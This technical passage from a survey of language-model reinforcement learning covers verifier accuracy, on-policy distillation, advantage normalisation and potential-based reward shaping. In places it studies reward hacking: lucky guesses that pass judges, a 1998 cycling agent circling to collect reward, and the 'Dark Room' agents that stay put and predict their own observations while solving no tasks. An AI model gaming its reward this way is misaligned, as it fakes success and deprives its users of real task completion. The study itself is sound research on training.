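Scores rose 7 to 9 points on the three competition sets but fell nearly 10 points on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. The paper does not explain the drop. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all seven tests, by 4.6 points on average.

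The reward in both runs is a single yes or no for the whole episode, so the improvement came from a more accurate verdict rather than more frequent feedback. The verdict was still far from perfect. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 45.9% of the benchmark's lucky guesses, though it was at a disadvantage because the benchmark's solutions were selected for having confused it. CompassVerifier, a model built to compare final answers, caught 4.7%.

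To see whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in training, Wang and colleagues trained both policies with each of five verifiers. The verifiers' accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 73% to 82% and was almost linearly related to the policies' final scores. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in those scores that a straight line accounts for, was 0.937 for the smaller policy and 0.920 for the larger. For the smaller policy, each extra point of verifier accuracy went with about one more point on the tests. The paper's figures give a much lower $R^2$ for accuracy on final answers alone, at 0.55 and 0.44 respectively.

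Five points are weak evidence for a law, and a sixth does not fit. Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares final answers, scores 65.9% on the benchmark. At that score, the line for the smaller policy predicts a final score of about 26%, but training with Math-Verify gave 35.0%, better than training with two of the five models. A simple program's mistakes may be hard for a policy to exploit, and a benchmark of fixed solutions can't measure how easily a policy can exploit them.

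### Measuring a judge before training on it

A published score is a starting point, but a trainer needs to know how accurate a judge is on the text it will score in training. This requires sampling the policy's own solutions to the training problems and having experts label them. The sample should include problems the policy usually fails, because judges are less accurate on those problems and methods like VeriGate use judges only there. For step labels, experts need only mark the first error in each solution, as in ProcessBench, because it is often unclear how to label later steps.

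A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss the failures that matter. If 17% of solutions are lucky guesses, a judge that checks only the final answer is right 83% of the time and catches none of them. The trainer should therefore report separately how many lucky guesses the judge approves and how many sound solutions it rejects. The sample also has to be large enough for a precise estimate. The judge in *ReCode* has an accuracy of 62.6% on 219 pairs, with a margin of error of about 6 points. On the 2,530 solutions of the PRIME benchmark, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of about 1.6 points.

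If experts are too expensive, a different model can provide some of the labels. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which penalises individual lines of generated web code, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge during training and Claude Opus 4.6 to evaluate the result. This protects against quirks of one model, but perhaps not against preferences that related models share.

A last test of the judge needs only the known answers. The policy writes perhaps 20 solutions to each problem, the judge picks the one it scores highest, and the trainer compares the accuracy of these picks with that of a majority vote over the final answers. When Rizvi and colleagues did this with their own PRM, the judge's picks were more accurate than the vote on GSM8K (80.0% to 74.9%) but less accurate on the harder MATH problems (20.9% to 23.4%).

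## Supervising every token with a teacher

A process reward model needs training before it can score anything. An ordinary language model can score another model's text without that training, because its next-token probabilities can serve as the scores. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, generates an answer, and a second model, the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. The update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

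Trainers have long distilled models by having a student model imitate text that a teacher model wrote. But when the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and its errors compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, so the teacher's probabilities cover the kind of text the student actually produces.

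### Measuring the disagreement at one token

The usual measure of disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer up to position $t$, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

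Suppose the student is working on the ticket problem, has written "The buyer pays the fee", and knows only three words:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Log of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.98 | −0.29 |
| repeatedly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.08 |
| twice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a divergence of 0.78. A trainer can instead use only the word the student wrote. That word's advantage is the negative log of the ratio, so "repeatedly" gets −1.79 and "once" gets 0.98. Using the whole vocabulary removes sampling noise and covers the words the student didn't write. But it takes more memory, so many programs keep only the 16 or 100 most likely tokens.

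Forward KL swaps the two models' roles and weights each word by the teacher's probability, which gives 0.61 in this example. It strongly pushes the student to give more probability to words the teacher favors but the student almost never writes. Reverse KL mainly shifts probability among things the student already writes, so trainers who use it often begin with a round of imitation.

### Results with a stronger teacher

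Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from October 2025, tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Imitating solutions to 400,000 prompts had brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The essay compares the computation, in arithmetic operations, with what further imitation would need:

| Route from 60% to 70% | Student's computation | Teacher's computation |
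|---|---|---|
| Imitating 1.6 million more solutions | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The saving is ninefold if the solutions already exist and about thirtyfold if the teacher has to write them. However, nobody ran the longer imitation, so its compute is extrapolated from the trend over the first 400,000 prompts. The Qwen team ran both of the methods it compared. Reinforcement learning took a similar model to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

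Neither comparison includes the computation used to create the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Because the student and teacher had the same architecture and starting point, this is good evidence that a signal for every token speeds up learning. But the signal can't replace the search for a better way to solve the problems. The computation for reinforcement learning had gone into that search, and the student only had to copy the result.

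The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student at everything. When the company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, the model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept its knowledge of the documents.

### The model as its own teacher

A lab that is training the best model available has no stronger teacher. Self-distillation creates one by giving a copy of the student information the student didn't have, such as an error message or a correct solution. The copy often predicts better as a result, and the update trains the student to make the same predictions without that information.

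Hübotter and colleagues call their version self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). If an attempt fails, the teacher's prompt includes the output of the test environment and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution. Recomputing the failed attempt's probabilities with this prompt takes much less time than generating text. The teacher improves during training because its weights follow the student's, but they have to follow slowly. When the teacher copied the student after every update, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. When the teacher changed more slowly, accuracy reached 50.6%.

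An index error on an empty list and a wrong average both earn an outcome reward of 0, but they lead to different messages in the teacher's prompt, which can change its probabilities at different tokens. To separate the benefit of these messages from that of scoring every token, the researchers averaged all of SDPO's advantages within an answer into one number. This version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helps even without finer credit assignment. Using separate advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked better still.

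Error messages and sample solutions also complement each other. On recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 39.9% with only the environment's output, 42.6% with only sample solutions, and 48.3% with both. In the main comparison, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Weaker models benefit less because they are worse at using the feedback, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

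Those coding results have a serious limitation. SDPO trained on the same problems that it was tested on, with half of each problem's test cases held back. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. After 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed as follows, in percentage points:

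| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, SDPO gained 17 to 18 points even on unseen test cases. The model had learned to solve those problems properly, but the skill did not carry over to new ones. Hübotter and colleagues had also reported gains in science and tool use, where they did test on new questions. In those areas, the re-test found that SDPO and GRPO had similar average accuracy on the subject used for training. But training on one science with SDPO lowered accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points on average, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

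Training can also aim to solve a single problem. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO separately on nine problems that the model almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that included the feedback. Until its first success, GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward can do no better than repeated sampling.

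### Criticism at the step that failed

Training can also use written feedback without converting it into token scores. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, a verifier, to comment on each step of a solution. The verifier has to write a verdict on every step, but it is rewarded only for judging correctly whether the final answer is right. According to a GPT-5 judge, it located the error correctly in 8% of cases at the start of training and 68% at the end.

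When a solution fails, the training program restarts the policy from the first step that the verifier faulted, with the criticism in the prompt. It also restarts the policy from every earlier step, since an unhelpful choice may have come before the mistake. Each restart is a new GRPO group with an outcome reward. The steps before the restart are part of the prompt, so the reward changes only the probabilities of what follows. This gives some credit assignment without numerical scores for individual steps.

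Results on MATH-500 separate the effects of the restarts and the criticism:

| Restarts from | Criticism | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts (plain GRPO) | No | 74.6% |
| The faulty step | No | 74.8% |
| The faulty step | Yes | 78.5% |
| Every step up to the faulty one | No | 79.1% |
| Every step up to the faulty one | Yes | 84.6% |
| The same, with step scores added to the reward | Yes | 82.6% |

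About half of the gain came from restarting at several points, which uses the verifier only to decide where to stop, and the rest came from the verifier's written feedback. Also using the verifier's verdicts as step rewards made the result worse. On problems the policy had never solved, 6.8% of the guided retries succeeded, and each success gives GRPO a group it can use for training.

Across five maths tests, the Qwen model averaged 51.1%. TANGO, an earlier method that converts a similar verifier's verdicts into step scores, averaged 46.1%, and GRPO averaged 37.0%. Zhang and colleagues took both Qwen baseline scores from the TANGO paper. Two of the five tests have only 30 problems each. With Llama, the scores were much closer, at 36.0%, 33.5% and 32.3% in the same order. All the methods had the same number of policy updates, but GRPO used less computation because it didn't train a verifier.

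The paper claims that bad criticism can't harm the policy, because retries that all fail have no effect on training. This argument applies only when every retry fails. If one retry succeeds by ignoring a false criticism, the update reinforces that retry, which is probably harmless but teaches the policy to disregard the verifier.

### When the teacher's preference is the wrong target

Distillation rewards resemblance to the teacher, as it did in Gernitis's experiment. The teacher can be wrong, and distillation can also penalize a student for writing "so" where the teacher prefers "therefore".

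Even a capable teacher can penalise an error too lightly, because it scores each token given the text before it. Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the words that began this reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable by then. That can be good credit assignment, since the fault lay earlier. But if the teacher fails to penalise the early words, its scores on later tokens don't make up for it.

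A teacher model that has seen the solution can reach the right answer and still miss most of a student's errors. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, showing it the solution raised its accuracy from 0% to 58.6%. When it had to continue from a student's error, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5%. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, the three models detected only 13.0% to 25.5% of the errors. They could reach the right answer by following the solution they had been shown, without identifying the student's error.

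Qiu and Agarwal also checked the training signal, because asking a teacher for a verdict is different from reading the probabilities it assigns. They measured whether the teacher disagreed more with incorrect solutions than with correct ones. In most settings, its disagreement distinguished the two at close to chance level. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) suggests this is likely because finding an error can require reasoning, and a teacher that only assigns probabilities doesn't write any reasoning.

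In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues published in January 2026, the teacher sees a worked solution to each maths problem and runs in Qwen3's thinking mode. In this mode, the model reasons at length before it answers. To study what students learn from such a teacher, Adhinarta and colleagues varied the solution and the mode separately. They then tested the 8-billion-parameter student on three competitions with thinking mode off. The untrained model scored 19.3% on the same test.

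| What the teacher saw | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The teacher's thinking mode produced the gain, and the solution either made no difference or reduced it. Students of thinking teachers wrote answers several times longer and often added the marker that closes a thinking block, though none was open. They had learned to think at length in a mode meant for short answers. Simply imitating written solutions taught this even better, with a score of 50.0%. When the students used thinking mode, all the variants gained only about two points over a base of 63.1%.

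The same paper compared the direction of the updates with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. OPSD's updates were almost identical from run to run, but they pointed slightly away from that direction (a cosine similarity of −0.157 to −0.172). GRPO's were very noisy but pointed slightly towards it (0.118 for the 8-billion-parameter model). So low noise, one of the main attractions of a dense signal, doesn't show that the signal is useful. But the comparison covers only the first step of training, and some of these students later improved a great deal by imitating the thinking style.

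Whether the solution is correct hardly matters either. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) gave the teacher correct or incorrect solutions from a stronger model, and the resulting students were similar. The two kinds of solution changed the teacher's probabilities in nearly the same way at most tokens. Trainers can therefore skip checking the solutions, but the result also suggests that little of the signal depends on whether the mathematics is right.

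Another difficulty would remain even with a perfect solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a proof that a student that can't see the teacher's extra information can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the teacher might have seen. A teacher that knows the total is £53 may give "53" a high probability before the student has done the multiplication. The student can't know the number at that point, so it may learn to guess early.

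The extra information can still be useful. Qiu and Agarwal also tested Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model. After 100 steps, it scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Both student and teacher used thinking mode in this test, so a teacher without the solution would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing.

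### Weighting the tokens after a disagreement

Standard OPSD gives every token the same weight. Hou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, make the weights depend on how the disagreement develops along the answer. Let $r_t$ be the divergence at token $t$, with a cap on what any one vocabulary entry can contribute, and let $\bar r$ be its average over the answer. The weights $c_t$ are

$$c_1 = 1, \qquad c_t = 1 + \lambda_{t-1}\, c_{t-1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \sigma\big(-\kappa\,(r_t - \bar r)\big),$$

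where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is 5. While the models roughly agree, $\lambda_t$ stays high and the weight builds up. A large disagreement brings $\lambda_t$ close to zero and resets the weight of the next token.

For five tokens with divergences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, DASH assigns weights of 1, 1.69, 2.17, 1.08 and 1.75. The token with the highest divergence gets the most weight, and the one after it gets about half as much. A plausible reason for this drop is that the teacher's predictions are less reliable when they follow text it would not have generated. DASH still trains on the rest of the answer, because every token keeps a weight of at least 1.

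| Model | Untrained | OPSD | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

These scores are averages over three competitions with 30 problems each. The OPSD and DASH scores also average four training runs. For each run, Hou and colleagues chose the checkpoint, out of ten, that scored best on those same competitions. This makes both methods look better than they are, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either score.

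Tests on the smallest model support the idea behind the weights. Reversing the rule, so that weight built up after large disagreements, left almost no gain over OPSD. Raising all the weights equally to DASH's average level added 0.7 points, whereas keeping DASH's pattern at OPSD's average level added 2.4, so the pattern matters more than the larger total. But DASH changes only how strongly the student follows the teacher at each token and does not check whether the teacher is right.

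### Tying the teacher to a verifier

A verifier can supply that check. The simplest combination adds the GRPO loss to the distillation loss, but it barely helps. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use the verifier to decide how far to trust the teacher on each problem. Their method, VOPD, has three steps:

1. The student writes four answers to a problem, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong.
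2. For each answer, the program computes how much more likely it is under the teacher than under a frozen copy of the original student. This is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities.
3. The program computes the correlation $c$ between these ratios and the verifier's marks. It is near 1 if the teacher favours the right answers and near −1 if it favours the wrong ones.

The student then learns from an adjusted target instead of the teacher's own probabilities:

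$$q(v) \propto \pi_T(v)^{\,1+\lambda c}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{-\lambda c},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original student and $\lambda$ is 0.25. If $c$ is positive, the target goes beyond the teacher in the direction away from the original student. In the three-word example, with the student's column as the reference, the teacher gives "once" 80%. The target is 86% if $c = 1$ and 71% if $c = -1$.

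So even when the teacher prefers exactly the wrong answers, the student still moves most of the way towards it. At this setting, the verifier adjusts the strength of the teacher's signal by at most a quarter and can't overrule it. The average results on eight maths tests, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that scored 64.2%, were:

| Training signal | 4-billion-parameter student | 1.7-billion-parameter student |
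|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| Distillation | 64.7% | 50.9% |
| Distillation plus GRPO | 64.8% | 51.0% |
| Fixed step beyond the teacher ($c = 1$ always) | 65.3% | 52.3% |
| VOPD | 66.4% | 53.3% |

The larger student slightly overtook its teacher. Part of VOPD's gain comes from going beyond the teacher, which needs no verifier. The verifier adds about one more point. One reason this difference is small is that about 65% of the groups in the smaller student's training were all correct or all wrong. VOPD can't compute a correlation for these groups, so it falls back on the fixed step. In an all-wrong group, this pushes the student past the teacher without any evidence that the teacher's approach works.

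### Literal checks on tokens

A teacher's probabilities express a preference, whereas some properties of a token are plain facts that a program can decide. A parser, the program that works out the grammatical structure of code, can read an answer from left to right and find the first token after which no valid program is possible. Suppose that a policy writing `median` leaves out a bracket:

```
s = sorted(xs
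return s[len(s) // 2]
```

Everything up to `xs` could still begin a valid program, because the next token might close the bracket. `return` can't come next, so the error is at `return`, and a training program can penalise that token alone. It should not score the later tokens, for the same reason it should not score the steps after the first error in a Lean proof. A grammar can also be used to check every token in the vocabulary at each position, as a teacher can, but it only determines whether each token is possible.

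Other tools can catch a few more errors. A type checker can reject `s[len(s) / 2]`, because ordinary division gives a decimal number and a list position must be a whole number. It can also find undefined names. Running the code reveals errors that depend on the input. The feedback in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments includes errors such as division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused the error.

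The reported position of an error is not always where the mistake is. If `median([])` raises an index error on the `return` line, that line may work for every other input, and the mistake is that no earlier line handles the empty list. Penalizing the tokens of the reported line would then punish good code. Syntax errors have a milder version of this problem. The parser can show that the code before the error could have been completed into a valid program, but not that this would have been the program the policy was trying to write.

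None of these tools can check whether the code does what it is supposed to do. `return s[len(s) // 2]` passes every check on grammar and types but still gives the wrong answer for lists of even length. The checks also provide little information once a model rarely makes grammar or type errors, and a sampling program can prevent many of these errors by blocking tokens that the grammar doesn't allow. The checks are most useful for weak models, unfamiliar programming languages and strict output formats.

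SDPO combines a literal check with a teacher. The interpreter shows with certainty that the code failed, but the teacher model can only estimate which tokens caused the failure.

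## Feeding step rewards into the update

A parser, a chess engine or a judge scores a step, but a policy gradient needs an advantage for every token. There are several ways to convert step scores into token advantages, and the choice can determine whether the same scores help a training run or make it fail.

### Totals, remaining sums and critics

Suppose a checker scores each correct step 1 and each wrong step −1. In the ticket problem, the policy writes that the booking fee applies once, then `4 * 12 = 48`, then `48 + 5 = 54`. These steps score 1, 1 and −1.

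The simplest delivery, as in ordinary GRPO, adds the scores and copies the total, 1, to every token. The alternative, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) mentions for versions of GRPO with process rewards, gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later scores count for less if it is below 1, but here it is 1. The sums are then 1, 0 and −1. Earlier scores drop out because a step cannot have affected them.

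Either number still needs a baseline. If other attempts at the problem average 0.5 per step, the expected sum is 1.5 from the first step onward, 1 from the second and 0.5 from the third.

| Step | Score | Advantage from the total | Advantage from the remaining sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee applies once | 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| `4 * 12 = 48` | 1 | −0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| `48 + 5 = 54` | −1 | −0.5 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

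Summing the rewards from each step onward removes some of the noise in credit assignment but does not isolate the error. The wrong addition gets three times the penalty of the first step. The multiplication is correct but also gets −1 because an error came after it, and only averaging over many episodes corrects this.

A critic can give the three steps different advantages even if the only reward is 0 for the wrong final answer. Suppose that it puts the chance of success at 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. The estimate then changes by +0.2, +0.1 and, when the wrong answer arrives, −0.8. PPO combines such changes by generalized advantage estimation, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) contrasts with the group averages of GRPO and RLOO:

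$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at step $t$. If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantages are the three changes, and the addition gets nearly all the blame. If $\lambda$ is 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that step, which gives −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8. A low $\lambda$ assigns credit more sharply but relies more on the critic's predictions, which are unreliable when the critic is untrained, as in T1's early run.

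In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared a critic with three simpler baselines, using the same step scores. All four performed about the same for the first 150 updates, and the critic made the forward and backward passes about 30% slower. They put each step's score on its last token and zero on the other tokens, so the sum of rewards from any token onward includes the score for that token's step.

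### Normalising each check separately

Another option is to normalise each check's score separately before combining the scores. *VeriLogic*, for example, compares each section of an answer only with the same section in other attempts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separately normalises different kinds of reward, such as correctness and format.

The motivating example for GDPO has two attempts and two pass-or-fail checks. If the first attempt passes neither check and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size). GRPO gives the same advantages if the second attempt passes both checks. GDPO normalises each check within the group before adding, so the advantages double to −1.41 and 1.41 when the second attempt passes both. It then normalises the sums across the batch to keep their overall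 size steady.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general that adding rewards before normalising gives many different patterns of results the same advantage. *Decomposer* (2026) adds that a component with high variance can dominate the sum regardless of the weights the trainer intended, as the four easy formatting items did in the rubric example.

Separate normalisation still loses some distinctions between attempts. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of three attempts pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. With equal weights, GDPO gives no update either, because the two checks have exactly opposite results and their normalised scores cancel. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here.

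Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is modest. More strikingly, the model never learned the format without the division by the standard deviation. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When the attempts in a group differ only in format, the division scales that difference up to the size a difference in correctness would have. Without the division, the format difference stays small by comparison.

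A second experiment used rewards for correct maths answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on AIME before this training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO therefore kept accuracy about the same while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

Changing the reward weights gave little control over answer length. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers, much as *ReCode* limits its judge. With this change, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

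### Rewards for progress that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding intermediate steps can change what the policy is optimised to do. Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 cycling simulation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Its designers rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

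Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that rules this out. The trainer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. For a language model, the state is the prompt and everything that has followed it. When the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$, it earns an extra reward of

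$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent therefore gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves to a worse one. Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. With $\gamma = 1$, riding in a circle back to the same state earns no net shaping reward. If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that this shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

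The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, and stays fixed while the policy trains.
- The shaping reward and the task reward use the same discount factor.
- The potential is zero wherever an episode ends. If $\gamma$ is 1, every policy must also reach an end eventually.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other form of added reward could change which policy is best.

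Later work relaxed some of the conditions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a potential can also depend on time without losing the guarantee. The paper also reports that a well-known method for turning arbitrary rewards into action-dependent potentials can change which policy is best. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential for language models based on predicted length, but notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that change during training and lists as an open problem how fast they can change without destabilising the learner.

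It is easy to forget that the potential must be zero at the end. Suppose a coding agent's potential is the fraction of tests its program currently passes, starting at zero. If the trainer leaves the last potential in place, the extra rewards add up to the final fraction passed, which is ordinary partial credit and can favour the wrong programs. To keep the guarantee, the final step must subtract all the extra reward the agent received for progress.

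As a result, the shaping has no effect in GRPO. In the ticket problem, suppose the potentials are the critic's estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, followed by 0 at the end. The shaping rewards are then +0.2, +0.1 and −0.8, which add up to −0.5. Every other attempt at the same prompt also gets a total of −0.5, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean.

If the trainer sums rewards from each step onward instead, the shaping contributes −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8, the negative of the potential at each step. This only adds another baseline, so the average gradient doesn't change. Shaping can do more when a critic learns from its own predictions. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for Q-learning, which keeps a table of value estimates, shaping is equivalent to starting the estimates at the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner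 a head start and a bad one can slow it down, but the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) studies a reward that resembles potential-based shaping and seems too small to do harm. It covers 74 training runs, mostly with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang preregistered each prediction by publishing a cryptographic hash of it before the relevant runs finished.

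The main environment was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks in at most 50 steps. The agent earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, it also had to predict features of what it would observe next, such as its location and whether a container would be open. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1 against the actual observation, and the extra reward was

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}),$$

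where $\Phi_t$ is the prediction score and $c$ was usually 0.1. These rewards telescope, so they can change the total for an episode by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. But the scores depend on the agent's own predictions as well as on the state, so the theorem from 1999 does not cover them.

In ALFWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop), all eleven runs that kept this reward with ordinary GRPO normalisation and no countermeasure collapsed. These runs covered all three model sizes, three values of $c$ and groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts. In HiddenRule-Gym, a synthetic environment, learning stalled instead, because success was already near the level of random play and could not fall much further.

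In ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4% by update 25, then declined, and was zero from update 85 onward. Its prediction accuracy reached 100%. Wang also compared a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model with a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent but solved no tasks. The study is named after an old puzzle in the theory of mind about why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room.

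### Why a smaller coefficient did not help

The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that four attempts all fail the task, and that their shaping scores $s_i$, the summed changes in prediction score, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The task reward is 0 for each, so the total rewards are $c\,s_i$. Their mean is $c\,\bar s$ and their standard deviation is $c\,\sigma_s$, where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. GRPO therefore computes

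$$A_i = \frac{c\,s_i - c\,\bar s}{c\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient $c$ cancels when the rewards are normalized into advantages. With $c = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.0224. With $c = 0.01$, all of these numbers are ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

| Shaping score | GRPO advantage, $c = 0.1$ | GRPO advantage, $c = 0.01$ | Mean subtracted only, $c = 0.1$ | Mean subtracted only, $c = 0.01$ |
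|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.03 | −0.003 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

In a group with one success and three failures, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 1.73. An attempt that failed but predicted well therefore gets more than three-quarters of the advantage of a real success. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the success gets 7.5 and the failed attempt with good predictions gets 0.03, so the ratio is 250 to 1 and the coefficient has its intended effect.

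The cancellation is exact only if nothing else varies within the group. Wang's agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and the software adds a constant of 0.000001 to the standard deviation. The result holds as long as the spread of the shaping rewards is much larger than both the penalty and the constant. Li and colleagues suspected that the same effect caused partial credit's early lead under GRPO.

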